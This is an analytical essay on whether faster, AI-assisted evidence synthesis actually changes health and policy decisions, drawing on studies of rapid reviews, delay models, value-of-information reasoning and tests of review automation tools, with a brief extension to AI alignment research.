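# Does faster automated evidence synthesis change decisions, and what does that imply for using AI to speed up safety research?

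## Evidence synthesis and the claim that speed will change decisions

Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining the existing studies on a question using a stated method. Doctors, regulators and guideline writers use it to decide which treatments to recommend. Governments also use it, though less regularly, on subjects such as crime and schooling. A thorough synthesis commonly takes a year or more. Artificial intelligence (AI) now speeds up several parts of the work, and many funders and researchers expect this to lead to better decisions.

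Uganda provides an example of the delay they want to remove. In March 2010, researchers at Makerere University in Kampala opened a service for health policymakers with urgent questions. *Feasibility of a rapid response mechanism to meet policymakers' urgent needs* (Mijumbi, Oxman and colleagues, 2014) describes its first 28 months. Thirty people, most of them in or attached to the Ministry of Health, sent in 65 questions and needed an answer in 13 days on average. Six questions had a deadline of five days, one had a deadline of 48 hours, and one had a deadline of 24 hours. Most often, the official had a meeting or debate coming up. One question came from the country's president and passed through senior officials to a mid-level policymaker, who brought it to the service.

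An official with five days cannot wait for a systematic review, the most thorough kind of synthesis. *Systematic review automation technologies* (Tsafnat, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) estimates that one typically takes 12 to 24 months. The Ugandan staff instead took the question by telephone, by email or in person, helped the official sharpen it, searched for existing research and wrote a brief of about four pages, which outside experts checked. If the deadline was under five days, a senior colleague checked the brief first and any corrections from outside followed later. The staff delivered 53 of the 65 answers on time.

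### The kinds of review and the steps in making one

A systematic review is an evidence synthesis that searches for all relevant studies under a protocol fixed in advance. Under the definition from Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, reviewers also choose their methods "with a view to minimizing bias" (quoted in Khangura, Konnyu and colleagues, 2012, *Evidence summaries*). Fixing the protocol in advance makes it harder for reviewers to pick the studies that support a conclusion they already favor.

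Tsafnat and colleagues divide the work into as many as 15 tasks. The outline below groups these tasks a little more coarsely and supplements them from the list in *Potential Roles of Large Language Models in the Production of Systematic Reviews*.

1. Set the question. For a treatment, reviewers name the population, the intervention, the alternative they compare it with and the outcome.
2. Check whether somebody has already answered it.
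3. Write and register the protocol, which lays down which studies will count and how the team will search for them and analyse them. Other researchers often review it at this point.
4. Design the search: the keywords, the databases, and some way of reaching studies that never appeared in a journal.
5. Run the search. Reviewers would rather read a useless paper than miss a relevant one, so a search can bring back tens of thousands of documents, of which as few as 0.3 per cent may be relevant.
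6. Screen the results, by title and abstract and then in full, normally with a second person checking.
7. Extract the data from each study that survives.
8. Judge the quality of each study and the risk that its design biased its result.
9. Combine the findings, either in words or by meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies into one estimate. About half of published systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, according to Khangura and colleagues.
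10. Write the report and submit it for publication.

Tsafnat and colleagues sort these tasks into creative and technical ones. Choosing the question and writing the protocol take judgement. After that, in their view, a team should only have to follow the protocol, which a machine can also do. In 2014 they imagined a review as a computer program that people could rerun whenever they needed the answer. Much of the current hope for AI rests on a similar idea. However, the list of tasks ends at publication, before any official has read the review.

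A rapid review shortens or omits steps of a systematic review to meet a deadline. This definition closely follows the one from Cochrane's methods group, reproduced in *Rapid reviews for health policy and systems decision-making* (Tricco, Straus and colleagues, 2022). The shortcuts vary. Khangura's team in Ottawa, which delivered in four to five weeks, read only reports in English, skipped papers it could not get electronically and did no meta-analysis of its own. It also came to rely almost entirely on systematic reviews published by others, and the Ugandan briefs relied on existing reviews in the same way. Such products are fast partly because others have already done the slower reviews. Some rapid reviews still take six months or more, according to *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders*, an account of Welsh work during COVID-19.

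A living review is one that its authors update continually as new studies appear. In *Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative*, the research charity Wellcome explains the need for living reviews with an example from the Zika outbreak in South America. A team began a systematic review in May 2016 and published it in January 2017. It covered more than 700 papers, but researchers had meanwhile published another 1,400 that it could not include.

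Knowledge translation is the study and practice of getting research findings used in policy and practice. *Integrated knowledge translation (iKT) in preclinical research* repeats a common definition that lists four activities: the synthesis, dissemination, exchange and ethically sound application of knowledge. A tool that makes reviews faster directly speeds up synthesis, but the other three activities may or may not speed up with it.

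### What counts as changing a decision

Most scholars who study the use of research in policy work with a typology that goes back to Carol Weiss in the 1970s. Use is instrumental when the evidence changes the choice, as when a ministry drops one programme and funds another because of what a review found. It is conceptual when the evidence changes how people think about a problem, perhaps long before anybody has a choice to make. It is symbolic when the evidence serves to defend a choice already made. *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya* reports all three kinds of use from interviews. Kenyan policymakers used a study of the health labour market to plan staffing, and they also used research to justify decisions they had already made, because research looks objective to other people.

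Only instrumental use directly tests the claim that speed will change decisions, because it means an official chose differently than they would have without the review. Conceptual use may matter more in the long run, but it builds up over years from many sources, so it is hard to tell what one review contributed or how much it helped to have it six months earlier. In symbolic use, a faster review gives an official a justification sooner but doesn't change the decision. Officials may not admit to symbolic use or even notice it, as *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing research impact, points out. A count of "uses" could therefore rise as reviews get faster even if every decision stays the same.

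The categories also don't cleanly separate decisions from other uses of research. In *Do policy-makers find commissioned rapid reviews useful?*, Moore, Redman and colleagues (2018) classed 338 reported uses of rapid reviews by Australian agencies as instrumental (174), conceptual (149) or symbolic (15). The instrumental uses include 27 cases in which an agency passed information on to stakeholders or the public, which need not involve a choice. The conceptual uses include 66 cases of setting priorities for action or investment, which seems to involve one. More importantly, Moore and colleagues count a use as instrumental if somebody applied the research directly to a problem, and an agency can do that and still adopt the policy it would have adopted anyway.

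In the Ugandan study, staff asked officials what they would do without a brief before writing it, and afterwards asked whether the course of action had changed. Officials said yes for 30 of the 65 questions and no for 25, and gave no response for 10. This is a better measure than most, but it relies on officials' own reports to the people who ran the service, and there was no comparison group. It also cannot separate the effect of speed from that of the other support officials received, such as help with framing the question and regular contact with a researcher. Changed decisions are also not necessarily better ones. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* calls it an untested assumption that more use of evidence brings policy closer to the evidence.

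### The claim and what it assumes

The claim is that evidence reviews arrive after the decision, and that faster reviews will arrive before it and lead to better decisions. People who have worked in government make this claim as readily as people who build the tools. Christopher Whitty had just stepped down as chief scientific adviser at Britain's Department for International Development when he wrote *What makes an academic paper useful for health policy?* (2015). He said that officials settle many quite complex questions in days, weeks or at most a few months, and that a paper that is 80 per cent right before the decision is worth ten that are 95 per cent right after it. Surveys of officials also suggest that timing matters. *Does knowledge brokering improve the quality of rapid review proposals?* cites a systematic review in which the most common barriers to using evidence were poor access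 to good, relevant research and a lack of timely research.

Will Moy, who runs the Campbell Collaboration, a producer of reviews on social policy, says in *Better results for less money* that public policymaking underuses evidence synthesis mostly because manual projects take several years. He adds that experts estimate AI could speed up the different stages by 30 to 90 per cent. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, announced £11.5 million over five years from October 2025 for an AI-driven synthesis project, as part of an international commitment of $126 million. The science minister, Lord Vallance, says in UKRI's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence* that policymakers often struggle to find the specific information they need in a mass of research, and less often lack evidence altogether.

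Faster synthesis will change decisions only if lateness is what keeps evidence out of them. Whitty is more careful about this than some who share his view. He names three main reasons why policy ignores evidence: nobody has done the research, policymakers cannot or will not use it, or academics fail to put it in usable form in time. He wrote about the last because it "should be the easiest to fix", which does not mean it is the largest. He also wants the synthesis done in advance, because there is almost no time to pull evidence together once a decision is under way. A slow review could meet that need if it started early enough.

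The Ugandan service gives a further reason for doubt, because it offered quick answers but something else held officials back from using it. Many were sceptical at first, some because they thought researchers did not understand their needs. Staff prompted 11 of the questions during the pilot. Requests jumped after staff promoted the service, but no district official ever sent one.

A fast answer also has to be accurate enough to improve on what the official would have done without it. Whitty's claim that one early paper is worth ten late ones comes with the condition that its authors state the limits of hurried work. In 2020, staff at Norway's public health institute produced reviews in one to three days and printed a warning in each that the method carried a risk of "overlooking key evidence or making misguided judgements" (Fretheim, Brurberg and Forland, 2020, *Rapid reviews for rapid decision-making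 during the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic*). Nobody knows well how large that risk is. Few studies have compared rapid and systematic reviews of the same question, and *Paper 2*, a methods guide from the series that Tricco and colleagues introduce, calls their results conflicting and inconclusive. AI adds its own uncertainty. NIHR's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) describes a test of Elicit, an AI review tool that some government and health bodies were already using although its reliability was still unknown.

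Finally, someone has to work out what a sound summary implies for a decision. Neither researchers nor policymakers are well placed to do this work, and it takes just as long when the summary arrives sooner. In *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions* (Mijumbi-Deve, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2017), eight Ugandan policymakers read the service's briefs and found them useful and credible, but complained that they contained no recommendations. Whitty would probably agree with leaving recommendations out. His department stopped asking review teams for a section on policy implications, because even teams that had reviewed the evidence very well usually understood the policy question poorly.

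People make a similar claim about research on AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers keep building more capable systems, and many people in the field fear that alignment research will not keep up. The argument is that if AI can do much of that research, methods for making systems safe will be ready before the systems that need them, and governments will have the findings they need in time to write good rules. It depends on similar assumptions. A shortage of timely research has to be the obstacle to safer or better governed AI, the research that AI produces has to be correct, and companies and governments have to act on it, even when that means delaying a product. Evidence from health ministries supports only indirect conclusions about AI, because a company deciding whether to release a model has different incentives and deadlines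 from a ministry choosing a health programme, and answers to different people.

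## When speeding up one stage changes the outcome

Speeding up one step in a long process can have a large effect or almost none, depending mostly on the other steps. Two small calculations, one about time and one about probability, help distinguish these cases.

### Delay as a sum of stages

Suppose a health ministry takes 10 weeks to frame a question, reviewers take 60 weeks to answer it, a panel takes 50 weeks to turn the review into guidance, and hospitals take 130 weeks to adopt the guidance, for a total of 250 weeks. These numbers are illustrative, though 60 weeks is normal for a systematic review. If AI cuts the review to one week, the total falls to 191 weeks, or by 24 per cent. An instant review would save only one more week. If hospitals adopted the guidance in half the time, that would save 65 weeks, which is more than the entire review takes.

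If a stage takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction *f* × (1 − 1/*s*). The saving can never exceed *f*, and a tenfold speed-up achieves nine-tenths of that maximum.

In practice the stages overlap, although the sum assumes that each waits for the one before. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, traced seven treatments for heart disease and mental illness and found it more accurate to picture research, policy and practice as parallel tracks, each of which may start before another has finished. Overlap can reduce the time saved by a faster review. If the guidance panel takes 40 weeks to assemble and starts when the reviewers do, cutting the review from 60 weeks to one saves 20 weeks instead of 59, because the panel isn't ready to use the review earlier.

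Some decisions skip the later stages, and then a faster review can matter far more than you would expect from the 24 per cent figure. Suppose a minister reads reviews directly and will decide in week 30. A review ready in week 11 instead of week 70 would arrive within the decision window, the period in which evidence can still affect a particular decision. A partial speed-up may still miss the window. Cutting 60 weeks by 90 per cent, the top of the range Moy reports for single stages, leaves six weeks, but the Ugandan officials needed answers in 13 days on average.

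### The 17-year figure

People who want research to reach patients sooner often say it takes 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but few measured the same thing. The table gives some of these delays.

| Subject | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various treatments | Original research | Use in practice | 17, from adding up separate studies |
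| Care of newborn babies | Earliest of four generations of papers, linked by citations | Latest generation | 13 to 21, average 17 |
| Drugs | Discovery | Sale | 10 to 17, average 12 |
| British clinical guidelines | Publication of a paper that the guideline cites | Guideline | 0 to 49, median 8 |
| AIDS trials | Registration of the trial | Publication | Median 5.5 |
| AIDS trials | First submission to a journal | Publication | Median 0.8 |

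The figure of 17 years appears in the first three rows, but it covers a different part of the process each time, and for drugs it is the upper limit. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, so researchers tend to miss the longest delays. The total in the first row is also uncertain. One of the studies used to calculate it gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

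An average time for the whole process from research to implementation doesn't show which stage is slow. Only one of the studies followed research all the way to implementation. Many of the others measured publication, which is easy to date, and there is little published evidence on how long grant applications and ethics approval take. A long delay isn't always waste, since some of the time is spent testing whether a treatment is safe.

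People usually cite a chapter by Balas and Boren (2000) for the 17-year figure. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, point out that the chapter also contains a more useful number. For nine areas of care, Balas and Boren estimated that clinicians take 15.6 years after a landmark study to apply its finding half the time. The finding takes 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 years to reach practice. If producing a review takes one or two of those 6.3 years, an instant review would shorten the total by 6 to 13 per cent. The saving could be larger if cheap reviews also led people to start them sooner, because much of the 6.3 years may pass before anyone begins one.

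These estimates are old, and the 15.6 years assumes that use rises steadily by 3.2 percentage points a year. Thomson and colleagues found that 77 of 135 recent articles citing the chapter still repeated the 17-year figure. *So what?* (2025) reports a newer study in which five cancer-control practices took between 13 years (advice to quit smoking) and 21 years (mammography) to get from publication to implementation.

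Shortening the delay between research and its health benefits would raise the return on research considerably, whichever stage is shortened. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on cardiovascular disease returned 9 per cent a year in better health, assuming a 17-year delay. The return would be 13 per cent with a 10-year delay and 6 per cent with a 25-year delay.

Finding the stage where delay does the most harm takes data on a particular treatment. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) does this for ticagrelor, a drug that Swedish doctors give after heart attacks to prevent clots. The European regulator approved it in December 2010, and Sweden agreed to pay for it in June 2011 and added it to national guidelines that December. The paper compares actual use up to 2015 with an ideal in which every eligible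 patient received the drug, or a similar one, from the beginning. Patients lost 2,941 quality-adjusted life years because of the shortfall, on a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

The delay in 2011, before hospitals used the drug much, accounted for 44 per cent of that loss. The slow rise to peak use, 79 per cent of eligible patients, accounted for another 22 per cent, and the failure to go beyond that peak accounted for 34 per cent. Quicker decisions on payment and guidelines might have reduced the loss in 2011, but they would have done little for patients whose doctors still did not prescribe the drug years later. Bringing every region up to the level of the best one would have recovered 39 per cent of the total loss.

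### A chain of probabilities

Time is only part of the problem, because a review can arrive early and still change nothing. It changes a decision if it arrives in time, its answer differs from current policy, the people deciding believe it, and the organisation acts on it. The chance of all four is a product:

P(change) = P(in time) × P(differs) × P(believed) × P(acts)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so P(believed) is the chance that officials believe a timely review that contradicts their policy. If the last three probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.3, and 40 per cent of reviews arrive in time, then 1.5 per cent of all reviews change a decision. If AI raises the share that arrive in time to 90 per cent, 3.4 per cent of all reviews change a decision.

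Out of 1,000 reviews, 34 would then change a decision instead of 15. Changing 19 more decisions about national health programmes could easily repay the cost of the software. But 966 reviews would still not change a decision, and even perfect timeliness would raise the number that do to only about 38.

The bottleneck is the stage whose improvement would change the most decisions. In this example, raising the chance of action from 0.3 to 0.9, with timeliness left at 0.4, would give 4.5 per cent, so improving action could change more decisions than improving speed. A figure as low as 0.3 is plausible, given that US city governments have adopted only a minority of the measures they tested themselves. But AI might well make most reviews timely within a few years, while it is much harder to see how anyone would triple the chance that an organisation acts. Because the factors multiply, improving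 one also makes improvements to the others more valuable. Raising both timeliness and action to 0.9 would give 10 per cent.

Speed can also lower the other factors. If officials trust a hurried or machine-written review less, and the chance that they believe it falls from 0.5 to below about 0.22, the whole gain from better timing disappears. People also tend to dismiss a result as a false positive if they thought it very unlikely beforehand, according to *Rounding up the usual suspects* (2021), a paper on confirmation bias in epidemiology. Officials may therefore be least likely to believe the reviews that disagree most with current policy. The paper recommends studying questions where the answer could plausibly go either way, which would also be a good way to choose questions for reviews.

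Evidence can do little to settle some questions. Whitty places policies on a scale from technical to political, and says science has little to offer when choosing between spending on primary schools and spending on stroke care.

Faster reviews are also cheaper, so teams could produce more of them. But ten times as many reviews would probably change fewer than ten times as many decisions, because officials have limited time to read reviews and organisations can only change so many things at once.

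### What evidence is worth to a decision

Decision theorists can estimate the value of evidence before anyone collects it. This value of information is the expected result of choosing with the evidence minus the expected result of choosing without it. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of the sample information that a study of a given size would provide.

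Suppose a ministry is considering a programme that has a 70 per cent chance of saving 100 lives and a 30 per cent chance of causing 50 deaths, perhaps by drawing nurses away from other work. On current knowledge the ministry should go ahead, because it can expect to save 55 lives (70 minus 15). A perfect review would let it drop the programme if it was going to be harmful, which raises the expected number to 70. The review therefore saves 15 more lives on average, even though it will most likely just confirm the plan.

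If the ministry would go ahead whatever the review found, the review has no value for this decision. Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, a set of teaching slides, states the rule as "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." The review also has no value if the ministry has already made a choice it cannot undo. A health official quoted in *Views of health system policymakers on the role of research* (2016), an Israeli study, said that late evidence "at most, confirms the decisions you already made".

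Now suppose the ministry must delay the programme until the review is ready. If waiting loses a tenth of the programme's benefit, the expected result is 63 lives, which is still better than going ahead at once. If waiting loses a quarter, the result is 52.5, and the ministry does better without the review. The break-even point is a loss of about 21 per cent. A faster review can therefore change the better choice from acting without the evidence to waiting for it.

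In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to chemicals. They compare two hypothetical toxicity tests, one that takes a year and costs $5,000, and a more precise one that takes five years and costs $5 million. They assume a regulator that protects 350 million people and acts only when confident that a chemical exceeds a set level of risk. For a potentially fatal chemical about which little is known, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion if both gave instant results. Once they count the harm people suffer during the wait, the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion for the precise one.

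When the regulator knows more about the chemical at the start, the precise test is instead worth more despite the delay, because the quick test less often gives the regulator enough confidence to act. The quick test still returns more per dollar. For a regulator that weighs health benefits against the cost of controls, the quick test is better when the risk is very low or very high, since both tests lead to the same decision. The precise test is more likely to be worth the wait when the risk is in between.

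The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where several of these researchers work, used the framework to assess its own rapid method. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares a rapid assessment, which uses a five-day animal study and takes less than a year, with a traditional one, which uses a two-year rodent study and can take several years. The rapid method performed better in most scenarios.

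Both analyses assume a regulator that follows its decision rule as soon as the evidence is good enough. This sets the chances of belief and action in the chain to one, so their results are upper limits on what speed can achieve in a real agency. Health economists have a method that drops this assumption. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (2024) credits Fenwick and colleagues with first comparing the value of better information with the value of better implementation, to show which of the two a health service should pay for.

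### When to hurry and when to wait

Speed matters most when the decision window is short and harm grows with each week of delay. It also helps if officials can reverse the decision, because they can act on a rough answer and correct it later. A budget meeting has a fixed date, but in an epidemic, or in AI, where safety research competes with the release of new models, the window may close without a set deadline.

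Haste does more harm when a mistake is hard to undo. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* (2021) describes a doctor deciding when to put a heart patient on a transplant list. Waiting has value here because the outcome is uncertain, a transplant is irreversible, and the doctor can still list the patient later. High stakes alone do not determine whether to decide quickly, because they make both a wrong decision and a late one more harmful.

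Whether to wait for more evidence can depend on whether the harm from waiting is permanent. In *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) imagine a new drug that seems to cure 65 per cent of patients, against 55 per cent for the existing treatment. The disease has 500 new patients a year, and a further trial would take two years. They calculate that patients would lose 127 years of healthy life if the drug were held back, but that a better-informed decision would gain 436 over the following decade, so the regulator should wait. But they count only the health that patients lose during those two years. If the 900 patients who miss the drug could never benefit from it later, each would lose about 0.9 healthy years on the same figures. The total loss from waiting would then be about 790 years, and approving the drug at once would be better.

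Regulators can sometimes approve a treatment while research continues. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024) advises against this if approval would be costly to reverse, for example because clinics would have to buy expensive equipment or switch patients back to another treatment. Krebs and colleagues note that approval can also make the research harder, because it is difficult to recruit patients for a trial of a drug that is already widely available.

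## How much time automation saves in a review

Automation can only save time that a review now takes, so the baseline matters. In 2017 Borah and colleagues analysed 195 medical reviews from PROSPERO, an international register of review protocols. Teams took 67 weeks on average to write and publish one, as *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* reports. A 2018 case study by Pham and colleagues gives almost the same duration, 66 weeks, and puts the labour at 881 person-hours. Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues (2025) cite it in *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*

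One person working full time would finish 881 hours of work in about 23 weeks. Spread over 66 weeks, the work comes to only 13 hours a week for the whole team, so much of the duration is probably waiting, for instance for colleagues with other jobs or for a journal's referees. Cochrane relies largely on volunteer health professionals, and *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* gives an older estimate of 2.4 years for the median time from a Cochrane protocol to the published review.

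Reviewers tend to underestimate how long they will need. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review of animal studies?* found that teams expected to finish in a median of 6.8 months, but took a median of 11.5 months to submit the review to a journal and 16.2 months to publish it.

### Which steps AI shortens

Language models can suggest a review question and draft a protocol in minutes. A person must then check both, according to the March 2026 edition of RAISE, the guidance on responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis that Cochrane advises its authors to follow. Setting the question and protocol takes more judgement than labour, so a quick draft saves little time.

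Older language models did worst at searching. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed 19 comparisons of AI with human reviewers. In the three that tested searching, the tools missed between 68 and 96 per cent of the relevant studies. In one comparison, two chatbots took 5 and 57 minutes over searches that took people 644 minutes. These were early versions of ChatGPT and its rivals, and current systems may search much better. RAISE accepts AI search agents for getting a sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. There isn't much time to save on searching anyway. In *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, the median time for all their tasks in a review, mostly designing and adapting the search, was 18.5 hours, about 2 per cent of Pham's 881 hours.

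Automating screening saves far more time. Abogunrin and colleagues found 25 studies of the time or work that automation saved, most of them about screening, and 17 of the 25 reported a reduction of more than half. In one, a team using automation checked studies for eligibility in 11 hours 48 minutes, while a team without it took 41 hours 33 minutes. These findings call for some caution because 14 of the 25 studies were conference presentations, the results were self-reported, and the four reviewers worked for the drug company Roche and the research contractor Cytel. The savings are probably real, though, because so many studies reported large ones.

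Pham and colleagues calculated that machine learning reduced the number of abstracts people had to read by up to 63 per cent, which saved 91 to 95 hours per review. That is only roughly a tenth of the 881 hours for a whole review.

AI's errors in data extraction are a weaker objection to using it when they are compared with human errors. The older models in the review by Clark and colleagues got a median of 14 per cent of items wrong. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that human reviewers get around 15 per cent wrong, though most of their mistakes are minor. The two figures come from different studies, which may not have counted errors in the same way. How much time AI saves on extraction depends on how its output is checked, and much of the saving is lost if somebody has to find every number again in the original paper.

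Judging the risk of bias is harder to automate, and the same older models got a median of 27 per cent of these assessments wrong. Pooling results was already quick. Statistical software combines them almost instantly once somebody has decided which ones belong together, and Abogunrin and colleagues cite an automated system that repeated a complex meta-analysis in two minutes. AI also drafts text quickly, but people have to revise it. The review then goes to referees and editors. For the animal studies, the gap between the median times to submission and publication was nearly five months, and none of the tools for reviewers shortens that gap.

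### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

The most striking accuracy figures come from otto-SR, a system built on large language models. Bobrovitz and colleagues (2025) described it in the first version of *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*, and the abstract of the revised version describes four tests.

The first test covered screening, with 32,357 records from five reviews. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones that it rejects. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7 per cent and a specificity of 97.9 per cent, compared with 81.7 and 98.1 per cent for human researchers. At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records and 100 were eligible, otto-SR would miss 3 eligible studies and wrongly keep 208 ineligible ones, while the humans would miss 18 and wrongly keep 188. The missed studies matter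 more than the wrongly kept ones, because reviewers will probably never see them again.

In the second test, otto-SR extracted 93.1 per cent of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7 per cent for the humans. The third test compared otto-SR's judgements about bias in 345 studies with a reference standard. Agreement was very high on two of the three standard checklists (0.98 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and lower on the checklist for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

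The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis of each of the 12 reviews in a complete Cochrane issue, starting from 146,276 records. The original preprint said this took two days and represented about 12 work-years of traditional work. Both figures need care, because 12 work-years is a year of labour per review, around twice the 881 hours in Pham's case, and the two days covered only the main analyses, not the secondary outcomes, discussion and refereeing of a finished review. The revised abstract leaves out both figures and presents otto-SR as a way to automate three tasks.

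otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64, and in the median review it wrongly excluded none. Some of the additional studies may simply be newer, since the system was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. After two people had checked the screening and the data, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

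Statistical significance changed in three of the 12 reviews, but the team didn't ask a guideline panel whether its decisions would have changed too. A result can cross the significance threshold when the estimate barely moves, for example because a few more trials make it more precise. A panel also looks at the size of the effect, the harms, the cost and the quality of the trials. It might have recommended the same treatment before and after a change in significance, or changed its mind about a review where significance stayed the same. The sample is also tiny. If the 12 reviews were a random draw, the true share in which significance changes could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

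The result is relevant to another probability in the chain, that a review's answer differs from current policy. If human teams really miss many eligible studies, AI might change some decisions by making reviews more complete, even where nobody was waiting for the results. Speed would help mainly by making old reviews easier to repeat.

### What happened to whole reviews

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses Echavez and colleagues, 2025) measured the whole review process, including what happens between tasks, which tests of single tasks leave out. The study followed 39 reviews that clients commissioned from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health between August 2020 and January 2023, and counted the weeks from commission to approval for delivery, including peer review. Reviews that used machine-learning tools as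 an internal support team recommended took 27.6 weeks on average, compared with 28.2 weeks for reviews without such tools. The reviews with the tools also used more labour, 667 person-hours compared with 291.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for duration runs from a review 47 per cent shorter with the tools to one 58 per cent longer. For labour, it runs from about a third as many hours to 38 times as many. The study is too small to show whether the tools save time.

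The tools were not assigned at random, either. If the support team mostly recommended them for reviews with many records to screen, those reviews would have needed more hours anyway. Rose and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could do so only roughly with 39 reviews, 27 of which used some AI. The tools also predated the wide availability of generative AI. They ranked records by likely relevance, sorted them by study design or grouped similar documents.

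I find it most informative that, in the Norwegian averages, more than twice the labour went with almost exactly the same number of weeks.

If that pattern holds more widely, the duration of a review depends only loosely on the hours of work in it, so reducing those hours will not reliably make the review finish sooner.

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a British comparison that did involve generative AI, which the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran with two government departments in early 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience separately wrote a rapid review on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in Britain, using the same brief and the same criteria for including studies. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI search tools, Elicit and Consensus.

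| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher who used AI finished in 23 per cent less time. Reaching the first draft took 36 fewer hours, but the officials thought that draft was weaker than the one written without AI, and the additional revisions reduced the saving by almost 9 hours.

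The two reviews shared only 4 references, out of about 20 in each, though two of their three conclusions were similar. Two people searching a broad subject for a fortnight would probably have chosen quite different references even without AI. Because each review had only one researcher, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the person, and Egan and colleagues call it a case study whose results do not generalise. The models used are also long out of date.

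### Systems that do the whole review

Newer systems try to run every stage of a review. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of AI agents that takes a question in ordinary language, searches, screens, extracts the statistics and pools them. Its pooled estimates came out close to those of expert meta-analyses. That is encouraging, but because a pooled estimate is an average, errors in individual studies can cancel out.

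In *MetaRigor* (November 2026), Xie, Li and colleagues look more closely at such errors and point out that a system can copy a number correctly and still have the wrong result. A trial may report deaths after 30 days and after a year, for several groups of patients, and only one of those figures answers the review's question. Their system therefore labels every result with its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. Ordinary software does the calculations and checks each source, and the language model handles the parts that need interpretation.

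In an end-to-end test on seven cases, the system had an F1 score of 77 per cent, almost 10 percentage points above the best competitor. F1 falls both when a system misses correct results and when it delivers wrong ones. The system scored 86 per cent on delivering complete results when the researchers supplied the correct inputs from earlier stages. The tests aren't identical, but I would expect a lower score when mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. Xie and colleagues traced such mistakes through the outputs of three systems, where a mismatched result changed the statistics, then the assessment of bias, and finally the report. At this level of accuracy a person still has to check the work, and a mistake from an early stage may take a long time to find.

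### Cochrane's objections and its trial

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told The New Republic that the current way of doing reviews is "not sustainable" (*How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*). She is also the lead author of a joint position statement by Cochrane and three other producers of reviews (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). It lets review authors use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. People must oversee the AI, and review authors must report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement.

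RAISE turns this into advice for each task by sorting uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to not acceptable. In one of the categories in between, a person typically has to read the entire output and correct any errors, which limits how much time AI can save.

Rupa Sarkar, who became Cochrane's editor-in-chief in March 2026, is more sceptical. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, she reports that in Cochrane's tests so far, each review has taken longer from start to finish with AI than by hand. Both the tool and its operator need long training before the results are reliable. She also objects that private companies make most of the tools and keep their workings secret, so nobody can check whether a tool favours trials that suit a particular drug maker.

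Sarkar would rather use AI to build shared, human-checked databases of studies. A team reviewing malaria treatments for children and another reviewing them for adults could then use the same database instead of each screening studies and extracting data separately. She estimates this would save days of manual work on an average review, which is modest next to 67 weeks.

Developers argue the opposite mainly from accuracy figures like those for otto-SR. If human screeners miss 18 per cent of eligible studies, manual work is a poor standard. Teams also need to do most of the training only once, so a team's tenth review with a tool should go faster than its first. I think both points are fair, but neither contradicts Sarkar's report of how long her teams have taken so far.

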